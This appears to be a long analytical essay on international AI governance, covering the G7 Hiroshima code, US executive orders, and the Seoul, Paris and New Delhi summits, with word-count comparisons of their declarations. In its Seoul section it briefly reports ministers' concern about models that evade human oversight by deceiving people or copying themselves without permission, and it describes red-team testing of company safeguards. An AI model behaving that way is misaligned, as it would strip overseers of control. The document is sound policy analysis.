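Before listing the eleven actions, the G7 governments state that some uses of advanced AI are "not acceptable", including those that undermine democratic values or pose substantial risks to human rights. The AI Act similarly bans practices that it classes as an unacceptable risk. The resemblance is only structural, because developers face fines for breaking the AI Act's prohibitions but no penalty for ignoring the G7's statement.

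The AI Act drafts also covered subjects that the White House had left out. Amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 would have required developers of foundation models to reduce risks to fundamental rights, democracy and the environment. Developers would also have had to manage the quality of their training data and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in it. The code's eleventh and final action, on data and intellectual property, is the closest match to these amendments, but the G7 left out any duty to publish a copyright summary. The EU may have pushed for this action, but Japan also had a reason to want it, since its own April meeting had already raised copyright and privacy.

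Vestager suggested watermarking and external audits in May. The code includes watermarking, but so did the American commitments, so it can't be counted as a European success. The code doesn't include external audits. Its closest provision is a call for "independent external testing", which resembles the companies' promise of outside red-teaming.

The EU may have most needed the negotiations to leave it free to continue with its law. The governments accepted that jurisdictions could take "their own unique approaches", and the ministers had already described a range of approaches, from legal frameworks to voluntary commitments. Moody's *EC launches survey on G7 principles on generative AI* (2023) records the Commission's assurance that the principles would have no impact on the AI Act negotiations. With that settled, the EU gave up little by accepting American wording in a voluntary document.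 In the terms of the standards game, it had a good outside option because it could still legislate for a large market if it disliked the G7's text.

The code may in turn have influenced the Act. EU negotiators reached their political agreement on 8 December 2023, five weeks after the G7 leaders released the code. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024) summarises the Act's duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks as model evaluation, risk management and cybersecurity protections. The code also includes all three, but they were common demands by then, and Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the EU's approach to older worries about how algorithms affect health, safety and rights.

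### The executive order of 30 October

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the day the G7 released the code. Unlike the July commitments, the order had legal force. Verdict, a business technology site, reported that the Defense Production Act would be used to require developers of systems that could endanger national security or public health to give the government their safety test results before release. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the order's reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold the EU later chose.

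Most of the code's content cannot have come from the order, even though the two share a date, because ten of the principles were public by 7 September and the eleventh by 13 October. The order and the code are better understood as two products of the same American policy. According to the fact sheet in AGORA's archive, the White House was already preparing an order when it announced the companies' commitments in July. In the separate document that sets out the commitments, it promised to work with allies on an international code.

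The phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy" appears in the title of the July commitments, then in the G7 ministers' September statement, and finally in both the title of the order and the opening paragraph of the code. The three adjectives in that order were the White House's heading for its own programme, whereas "trustworthy" alone would have suggested the OECD as the source.

American policy had changed before it reached the G7. Christodorescu and colleagues write that the White House published voluntary guidelines, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The Blueprint covered fairness and accountability in automated decisions that affect people's rights. ChatGPT shifted attention in Washington from harmful uses of AI to the capabilities of the models themselves. If the G7 had negotiated a code a year earlier, it might have borrowed from a quite different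 American document.

### Chair and author

Japan decided when the G7 would discuss generative AI, and Hiroshima gave the process its name. Japan led the ministers through a fixed sequence: the OECD's survey, then the principles, then the code. The year-end deadline left little time to write a new text, which helped any government that already had one. Under Japan's chairmanship, the G7 also added a twelfth principle for everyone who uses AI, which the code for developers does not include.

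Japanese policy is much harder to find in the wording. Japan's ministries published their AI guidelines for business in April 2024, almost six months after the code, so the code can't have been modelled on them. The best candidate for a Japanese addition is the action on data. According to Digital Watch's *Opening Session*, Japan's Minister Suzuki spoke of the need to handle the data fed into AI systems appropriately. But Suzuki also mentioned safety assessments, limitations and privacy policies, and may just have been summarising the draft.

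Tallberg's theory predicts that a chair will steer an agreement towards its own preferences. If Japan did so, it was mostly by choosing the topic and the pace. Japan may have cared more about reaching an agreement during its presidency than about whose wording it used. In Young's terms, Japan provided the entrepreneurial leadership and the United States provided much of the intellectual leadership.

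The United States also had a great deal of power, so it is difficult to say how much moving first mattered. All seven companies in the July announcement were American. By adopting terms these firms had already accepted, the other governments could expect little resistance from the developers they most wanted to reach. If Canada had published the same eight commitments in July, signed by Canadian start-ups, the G7 would probably have borrowed less.

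### From signatures to reports

On the day the G7 released the code, von der Leyen asked developers to sign it, and the Commission said it would soon announce the first signatories. That plan seems to have lapsed. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) found that nine of the sixteen companies in the Seoul pledge had also made the White House commitments, but the Seoul companies had not explicitly endorsed the G7 code. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) also notes that companies had not signed on to the code, though they had signed on to some national commitments.

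Inflection publicly supported the Hiroshima code, and Anthropic wrote in November 2023 that the code would inform its practices alongside the White House commitments. But both companies had already agreed to much of the code's content in the United States, and neither made a new promise that anyone could check.

Japan tried to win over governments instead. In May 2024 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Friends Group at the OECD in Paris with 49 countries and regions, and by March 2026 it had 66. In his speech there, quoted in GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the dark side of AI*, Kishida warned of "the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation". The code lists weapons and cyberattacks first among the risks and disinformation near the end. Japan was promoting the process by emphasizing disinformation, the concern that the leaders had named in Hiroshima and one that many more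 governments were likely to share.

Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 turned to checking what companies did. The governments had promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. The OECD wrote a questionnaire based on the code and tested it from July to September 2024 with 20 organisations in ten countries. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* lists five countries outside the G7 among the ten, including Israel and Switzerland, but neither France nor Italy.

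The finished reporting framework opened in February 2025, and the OECD published the first reports in April. Organisations describe how they identify risks, what safeguards they use and how their practices fit the agreed principles, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. They include technology and telecommunications companies, advisory firms and educational institutions. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, NTT and Fujitsu among the participants. The first five had all made the White House commitments and are from the United States, which supplied most of the code's text. The other two are from Japan, which chaired the talks.

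In its analysis that September, the OECD found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate their systems. This finding relies on the organisations' own reports. Because reporting is voluntary, companies with weak safeguards can stay out, so the safeguards described in the average report will look better than those of the average developer. But all participants get the same questions under the framework, which makes it easier to notice when a company avoids one.

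A voluntary code can acquire legal weight in other ways. Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out that companies may refer to it in contracts, courts may consider it when deciding liability for harm, and governments may copy it into law. They also propose additions, including redress for people harmed by AI and guidelines for governments' own use of AI. Both additions would have addressed complaints that campaigners made around the Bletchley summit.

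The most promising legal route was through the EU. The AI Act called for a code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with it. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024) explored whether the EU could accept the G7 code as a presumption of conformity, so that developers who followed it would be presumed to comply with the Act unless someone showed otherwise. This would have required the G7 to make the code much more detailed by February 2025. The G7 launched a reporting framework that month, and the EU published a separate code of practice in July.

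### After the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The order's reporting duties had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump could end them by revoking the order because Congress had not written them into law.

The G7 code survived after the US government abandoned the related order. The reporting framework opened the following month, and American companies still filed reports in April. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), published in October, still describes a voluntary code with eleven commitments that companies report on through the OECD. The 2026 Paris Declaration also refers to the Hiroshima process.

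The revoked order had burdened American developers, and the new administration wanted to remove such burdens. The code placed no obligations on the American government and let each company decide whether to take part, so there was little reason to attack it. Its survival therefore does not show that the voluntary text was stronger than the binding one, and it is weak evidence of lock-in. The G7 called the code a living document in 2023 and promised to review and update it as the technology changed, but three years later the eleven actions were still those released in October 2023.

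## What did Seoul keep from Bletchley, and what did it change?

South Korea took over as host for the Seoul summit of May 2024, with Britain as co-host. National leaders ranked innovation and inclusivity equally with safety and wrote very little about frontier risk. Their ministers described that risk in more detail than the Bletchley Declaration had, and sixteen companies promised not to develop or release models whose risks they couldn't contain. The ministers also planned to work on shared limits for dangerous models before the next summit, but governments agreed on none by then.

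### The leaders' declaration

The leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) has only nine paragraphs. In the second, the leaders cite the work done at Bletchley and call safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals". They kept the idea that developers of frontier AI have a special responsibility, but changed Bletchley's "particularly strong" to "particular". The word "frontier" appears in only one sentence, and the leaders don't mention misuse, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

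In the same sentence, the leaders "note" the companies' safety commitments. Diplomats usually use "note" as a weaker endorsement than "welcome", the word the leaders use elsewhere in the declaration for a recent UN resolution on AI.

The leaders at Seoul also added a promise to keep working on putting the Hiroshima code into practice. They called for AI that promotes democratic values, a phrase missing from the Bletchley Declaration, and made new requests for environmentally sustainable AI and for linguistic and gender diversity.

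Most of what the leaders agreed about testing is in an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In it, they refer back to Bletchley's small session on safety testing and state their ambition to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They also praise safety institutes for their work on "commercially and publicly available AI systems", a description that leaves out military AI.

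### The ministers' statement

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is longer and has a section on each of the three goals. The word "frontier" occurs thirteen times, always in the section on safety or in the closing plans.

| Subject | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" |
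| Misuse | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Models that help non-state actors get chemical or biological weapons |
| Control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Models that evade oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission |
| Present harms | Disinformation, bias, unfairness and loss of privacy | Privacy, copyright and AI's use of energy |
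| Next step | Shared evidence and national policies | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit |

The most striking change concerns human control of AI. Before Bletchley, negotiators had removed a sentence about AI systems that might seek influence for themselves. Seven months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries accepted that a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" could pose severe risks. But they dropped the word "catastrophic" and did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks. Their paragraph on weapons covers only non-state actors, so it does not address governments using AI in their own weapons programmes.

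The ministers began the safety section by promising to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Kamala Harris had used almost the same phrase in London in November 2023, and the United States signed the statement. But the phrase is too common to prove that it came from her speech, and the ministers did not go on to list the harms she had described. Fairness, bias and disinformation all appear in the Bletchley Declaration but in none of the Seoul texts.

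The sections on innovation and inclusivity are mostly about benefits. The ministers promised start-ups and universities easier access to AI resources, and they supported the use of AI in welfare and healthcare. They also wanted more digital literacy and joint research with developing countries. Seoul therefore added much more to the agenda about sharing AI's benefits than about preventing its present harms. For example, a Kenyan official could quote the statement when asking for help to train researchers, but it offered little to a tenant rejected by faulty screening software.

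Only two of the ministers' plans had a date, and both concerned frontier risk. The ministers expected the final version of Yoshua Bengio's scientific report before the next summit, and they hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds by then.

### Where the three goals came from

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed safety, innovation and inclusiveness as the three values for AI in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that Yoon and his co-host, Rishi Sunak, had already published a joint article promoting the same three themes. The Korean press treated the two additions, innovation and inclusiveness, as the summit's main news. The Korea Times (2024) contrasted them with Bletchley, and Maeil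 Business Newspaper's *Global leaders adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit* called the agreement on them the summit's biggest achievement.

The goals also resemble South Korea's domestic policy. In September 2023 its government published a charter known as the Digital Bill of Rights, whose five principles are freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Safety and innovation are also Seoul goals, and inclusivity is close to what the charter says about fair access to technology. Yoon also told the summit that the world needed new digital norms, which the charter was meant to set.

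The AI bill then before South Korea's parliament is a weaker match. It covered innovation and safety by combining support for the AI industry with duties for high-risk uses, but many governments wanted that combination. The bill lapsed when the parliament's term ended a week after the summit, and the next parliament passed a new AI law that December.

Safety, innovation and inclusivity were not new ideas to the participants. The word "inclusive" occurs six times in the Bletchley Declaration, which also asks governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach. South Korea raised innovation and inclusivity from secondary themes to goals equal to safety and put them in the title of the Seoul Declaration.

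Other participants had their own reasons to agree. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) observes that France gave particular priority to innovation, and that discussion in India centred on AI's potential benefits for health, education and agriculture. France was due to host the next summit, which the Seoul leaders already called the "AI Action Summit". Governments that cared most about benefits may have accepted the paragraphs on severe risk in return for the other two sections. But no public draft shows such a bargain, and the joint article makes it unlikely that the three goals themselves came from last-minute negotiations.

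One short passage, in which the ministers encouraged companies to use low-power AI chips, can be linked to South Korea with more confidence. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention such chips, and South Korea is a major chip producer. Its science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised in the UK government's closing announcement to share the country's successes with low-power chips, and The Asia Business Daily headlined its report *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*.

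### What the companies promised

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined almost exactly as the British government had. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to follow a procedure that runs roughly as follows.

1. The company assesses a model's risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
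2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and monitors how close each model is to crossing one.
3. It explains which safeguards will keep the risks within those thresholds.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk, with safeguards in place, is below the threshold. "In the extreme", it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

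For example, a company might decide that a model guiding someone with an undergraduate biology degree through making a known pathogen would be intolerable. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company trains it to refuse such requests, adds filters and tightens security against theft. Testers then try to get past these safeguards. The company has promised to hold the model back if they succeed.

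This is a much more definite promise than the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments encouraged developers to be open about their plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities". But each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Under the pledge, trusted outsiders, including the company's home government "as appropriate", should have a say in the thresholds, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why, and may withhold commercially sensitive details. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that Bengio welcomed the pledge but said that regulation would have to accompany it.

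The pledge also doesn't define "severe risks", so companies could interpret the term themselves. METR's comparison of the published frameworks shows that by December 2025, most companies had concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Cohere and NVIDIA also included unlawful discrimination, a present harm that no government had asked them to cover at Seoul.

### From company policies to an international pledge

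The procedure began outside government. In 2023 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, proposed that developers decide in advance which capabilities were dangerous and what safeguards each would require. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first such policy on 19 September, crediting ARC Evals as well as "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States.

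Anthropic sorted models into levels, loosely based on the American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its safety measures fell behind. It limited the policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

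British officials then made the idea part of their preparations for Bletchley. In September 2023 the technology secretary asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On 27 October the government published its own guide, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). It describes nine practices, beginning with "responsible capability scaling", the government's name for the kind of policy that Anthropic had adopted. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said it was "heartened" by the government's support and wanted every frontier developer to have such a policy. Anthropic had good reason to want this, because a promise to pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have made it too.

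OpenAI told the British summit that it was setting up a team to assess catastrophic risks, and published a first framework that December. It would release a model only if the model's risk score was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop it only if the score was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said that the framework followed the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term.

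| Step | Anthropic, September 2023 | British guide, October 2023 | Seoul pledge, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Tests for warning signs during training | Assessment before development and release | Assessment throughout a model's life |
| Set limits | Capability levels | "Risk thresholds" | Thresholds for intolerable risk |
| Reduce risk | Set measures for each level | Set measures for each threshold, then a check of "residual risk" | Measures that keep "residual risks" below the threshold |
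| Stop | Pause training or delay release | Prepare to pause | Do not develop or deploy |

Ritchie and colleagues write that the Seoul pledge drew inspiration from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The pledge's content supports this, but its layout is closer to that of the British guide. Both documents cover risk assessment, thresholds, safeguards and stopping, in that order, followed by "internal accountability and governance" arrangements. The promise to stop is closer to the companies' policies, because the guide recommended only "preparations to pause".

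The pledge also repeats the eight White House commitments of July 2023. Before setting out the procedure, the companies affirmed these commitments, in the same order, as current practices, from red-teaming to using AI for the world's greatest challenges. Companies such as Samsung, Naver and Zhipu.ai, which had not been part of the American announcement, thus accepted its contents ten months later in Seoul.

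Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks, so the pledge required little more of them. It had more effect on companies without one. The idea of such frameworks reached an international text by much the same route as the definition of frontier AI. In both cases, a research organisation and a few companies developed an idea, and the British government repackaged it for a summit and used its position as host to spread it. At Seoul, though, the companies made the promises themselves, so no government had to bargain over the details or accept any duty.

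### Two hosts and an absent signatory

The two host governments described the results differently. The UK government's closing announcement had a headline about severe AI risks. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the agreements "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda" and said Britain would keep "the leading role". In the same announcement, Lee said the participants had established safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance.

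This is roughly what Tallberg's theory would predict if two chairs with different priorities shared the job. South Korea got its goals into the title, and Britain got the procedure for severe risks. Each could easily accept the other's addition because neither had to remove anything. However, the published documents don't show who drafted which paragraph, and South Korea also supported the work on safety, promising to create its own safety institute.

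The published documents don't explain why China joined the ministers' discussions but did not sign their statement. Objections to the leaders' references to the G7 and democratic values can't fully explain this, because the ministers' statement mentions neither. China might have objected to the ministers' more detailed paragraphs on risk, but it had already accepted Bletchley's wording on misuse and control.

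Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the summits as having two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller one for American allies. The main declaration at Bletchley came from the large track, while the leaders' declaration at Seoul came from the small one. Specific text was probably easier to write with fewer governments to satisfy and no need for China's signature. But the Seoul declaration was less useful as a global agreement, because China, one of the two leading AI powers, had not accepted it.

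In the companies' pledge, Zhipu.ai promised that its thresholds would align with relevant international agreements "to which their home governments are party". If the ministers had later agreed on thresholds, that clause would not have applied them to Zhipu.ai, because its home government was not party to the agreement.

### The thresholds governments did not set

The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify when the risk from a frontier model would be severe without safeguards. They also intended to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. The UK government presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. In September 2024, Belfield still saw developing these thresholds as a key next step for the summits and thought they could eventually become international safety standards.

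Governments had not agreed on shared thresholds by the 2025 Paris summit, and companies kept setting their own. METR's comparison shows how much these thresholds differed in December 2025. For biological weapons, OpenAI asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asked whether a model would increase the expected harm on a severe scale. One of Microsoft's tests was whether a model gave real help to an expert developing a new threat. The same model could cross one of these thresholds but not another. The EU's code of practice and a Californian law later required developers to set thresholds or risk tiers, but let each company choose the levels.

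The promise was weak from the start because the ministers recorded only an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration" and named no organisation to do the work. Belfield points out that the summits had no permanent secretariat and relied on whichever government was hosting. Sunak, whose government had promoted the idea, lost office in July 2024. The French hosts then organised their summit around five themes, including work and culture, and placed safety within one of them.

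The task itself was also difficult. The British guide of 2023 had warned that the science of testing was too immature for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably. Governments also faced the same temptation as in the fishing agreement, because a threshold could stop a country's leading company from releasing its best model while a foreign rival went ahead.

At Seoul, leaders diluted the British agenda for the first time by making frontier risk a minor part of a broader programme, but the ministers' statement and the companies' pledge made the same agenda more specific. That continuity is weak evidence of lock-in, because Britain was still co-chairing and South Korea wanted to add goals rather than remove the existing one. What happened to the thresholds afterwards is more informative. The companies' pledge on thresholds survived the change of host because each company could carry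 it out alone. The ministers' plan needed a government to keep organising the work, and it lapsed once Britain no longer shared the chair.

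## Why did the hosts in Paris and New Delhi change the subject?

France and India each built a summit around their existing domestic goals for AI, and neither country's main goal was safety. France used the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 to attract investment and promote AI for public purposes. India used the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 to call for wider access to the technology, and 87 states endorsed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". These summits are a better test of lock-in than Seoul was, because Britain was no longer a co-chair and both hosts wanted to focus on something other than safety.

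### The French commission of 2024

France started work on its position before the Bletchley summit. In September 2023 the government appointed a commission on artificial intelligence, chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot. Its members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, and Yann LeCun of Meta, one of the Bletchley participants who thought the risks fairly mild.

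The Artificial Intelligence Commission gave its advice in March 2024. The English summary, *Our AI* (2024), said that today's systems would not end humanity, "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some". The commission accepted that AI can reproduce stereotypes, leak confidential information and help people carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation, but it worried most about France falling behind. One American company held 80 per cent of the world market for designing graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and American investment in AI was twenty times French investment. The commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years.

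It also made three proposals for the rest of the world. A coalition of like-minded countries would set up a World AI Organization, which would share scientific findings and set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. A fund of €500 million a year would pay for AI in the public interest, such as free and open services or independent research. Anyone investing in computing power would offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries, so the owner of a data centre with 50,000 AI chips would offer 500 of them.

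The commission published these ideas two months before the Seoul summit and ten months before Donald Trump returned to office. Bouverot then became President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for organising the 2025 Paris summit, according to a record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. France therefore brought its national policy to the summit through Bouverot as well as through the commission's report.

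The commission's proposals had very different results once other governments were involved. At the summit, a group of founding members launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, which is close to what the commission wanted its fund to do. Instead of a World AI Organization, there was a working group of 29 states and 23 companies and other organisations, which France and India chaired and which met for seven months. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the group's work as finding points of consensus and mapping what AI governance needs. The 1 per cent contribution became a general aim of reducing digital divides. France could choose the subject, but it couldn't get other governments to accept binding standards or a fixed contribution.

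### A bigger summit with less room for risk

The British had limited their summit to about a hundred people, while the French invited more than a thousand, from over a hundred countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observes that this made consensus much harder but helped France attract money. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, attended all four summits. In Singh and Cuéllar's podcast *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next* (2026), he suggests that the French also wanted to be closer to the technological frontier, after European privacy law had given the world the impression that Europeans saw themselves mainly as regulators.

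The organisers left little space for the earlier agenda. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit, but the French programme gave them no session to report back. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe this in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British security think tank RUSI, and recall banners in the main hall promoting "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Companies and researchers presented their frameworks in hotels around the city instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room.

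The Paris summit's final statement was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI "for people and the planet". Its signatories wanted to make AI more accessible, support good jobs and reduce AI's environmental impact. They planned a network of observatories to study how AI affects employment, and the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* notes that they discussed AI's energy use at a summit for the first time. They also commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety but planned no further work on frontier risk. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, among the signatories.

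### Two refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. Vice President JD Vance said on 11 February that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He called the Biden administration too risk-averse and derided Kamala Harris's speech during the Bletchley summit, according to an Associated Press report in the Journal. He said the future of AI is "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also attacked European regulation and warned against working with authoritarian governments, hinting at China.

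Vance's speech explains the administration's attitude better than it explains the refusal to sign. The final statement gave safety much less attention than the Bletchley Declaration had, so an administration tired of the subject might have welcomed it. The American government gave no official reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in the *Times* that American officials had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Of the three, the statement left out only existential risk, which France had its own reasons to omit.

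Britain gave nearly opposite reasons. A spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text, but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Campos and Touzet thought this could be a sign that Britain was willing to defend what it had started at Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

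Many people suspected that Britain had followed the United States. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street denied it. But the official account was not entirely consistent. On the Monday, after the American objections became public, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the United States an "unignorable force". City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that the next day the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position.

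Britain's conduct a year later also weakens its explanation for not signing in Paris. The New Delhi Declaration contains even less on global governance than the Paris statement, and it mentions security only in a few general phrases about AI systems. Both Britain and the United States signed it. That fits the suspicion that Britain preferred not to sign without the Americans, though British ministers may also have found it easier to endorse a text that attempted so little.

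### How India arrived at "impact"

India co-chaired the 2025 Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi. Its officials saw AI mainly as a chance for development. In September 2025 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics and IT ministry, called the current wave of AI "probably the last opportunity" for the countries of the Global South to grow rich before they grow old. Trisha Ray, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, quotes Krishnan and links the New Delhi summit's theme to India's existing approach to digital technology. The government had built shared digital systems for businesses and public services to use, and it preferred to build rules into the design of such systems rather than rely on regulation alone. The New Delhi summit's main competition invited AI applications for uses such as farming, health and access to banking.

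India organised the summit around seven themes, or "chakras", from skills to energy efficiency. The Indian broadcaster NDTV had reported beforehand that the government would promote "AI for All", emphasising access, affordability and cooperation. NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026) found that the final text closely matched this plan.

On safety, though, the declaration's wording moved away from Indian policy. India's national AI programme has a section called "Safe & Trusted AI", which was funding thirteen safety projects, and the summit had a theme with the same name when Ray wrote. The declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". The word "safe" had been replaced by 10 February 2026, the date of the revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). That draft is almost identical to the final text, so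 officials had settled the wording before the leaders met, as they had at Bletchley. The Indian government had no obvious domestic reason to drop its own phrase. The change would have suited the Americans after Vance's speech, and the British, who had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in their institute's name a year earlier.

In each section of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026), the signatories describe a benefit of AI, such as faster science or better access to services, and then usually "take note" of a new charter, platform or set of principles. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the full text. The signatories promise no tests, reports or deadlines. On security, they "recognize the importance of security in AI systems", of voluntary, industry-led measures and of "appropriate policy frameworks".

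The number of signatories depends on the date and on whether the count includes organisations. India's public broadcaster reported 88 countries and organisations on 21 February (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The embassy's list has 89 names: 87 states, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. By late March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported 91 countries and organisations, which some reports describe as 91 countries.

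Eighty-seven states are about 45 per cent of the UN's members, well over the one-third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested as a tipping point for new norms. But their theory is about norms that states can keep or break, and this declaration contains very little that a government could break.

### What the companies promised in New Delhi

Companies also made a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, by a consultancy, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere alongside four Indian developers, including Sarvam AI. There were two commitments:

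- **Usage data.** Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said this would help governments make policy on matters such as jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.
- **Languages and cultures.** Companies will work with governments on data and tests that show how well AI performs in under-represented languages and settings. They keep "flexibility" over the methods, as Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* explains.

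Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the New Delhi pledges as safety commitments, but they are quite different from the Seoul pledge. Companies at Seoul promised to hold back a model if its risks were intolerable, while companies in New Delhi promised to find out whether their chatbots work as well in Tamil as in English. The New Delhi commitment does address a present harm, since poor advice in Tamil could hurt someone. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy.

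The title of the commitments still contains "frontier", the word the British had put at the centre of the first summit. At Bletchley and Seoul it referred to the models most likely to cause severe harm, but in New Delhi it referred to the leading companies whose help India wanted and no longer had anything to do with danger.

### Counting the words

The think tank CEPA found that the New Delhi Declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", and the full text confirms this. The table compares its word counts with those of the main declarations from the three earlier summits, leaving out annexes and lists of signatories. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based".

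| Text | Length in words (about) | "safety" | "risk" | "frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1,135 | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 680 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 Paris statement | 750 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 915 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every count falls from one text to the next until it reaches zero, and differences in length do not explain the decline. "Risk" occurs about 16 times per thousand words in the Bletchley text, 6 in the Seoul text and 1 in the 2025 Paris text.

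The word "safety" is a less reliable guide. Relative to length, it is slightly more common in the Seoul Declaration than in the Bletchley Declaration, even though the leaders at Seoul wrote nothing about misuse or loss of control. Three of its eight uses in the Seoul text are in the titles of a summit and two documents. Two of that text's four uses of "risk" are in "risk-based", which describes a style of regulation.

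Counts also depend on the document chosen. The ministers at Seoul used "frontier" thirteen times in their separate statement, so a table based on that text would show no decline between the first two summits. Counts also don't show who removed a word or how much the signatories cared about it, and they can miss a subject that appears under another name. The New Delhi text, for example, uses "security" twice, and a government could read those uses as covering the theft or misuse of a model.

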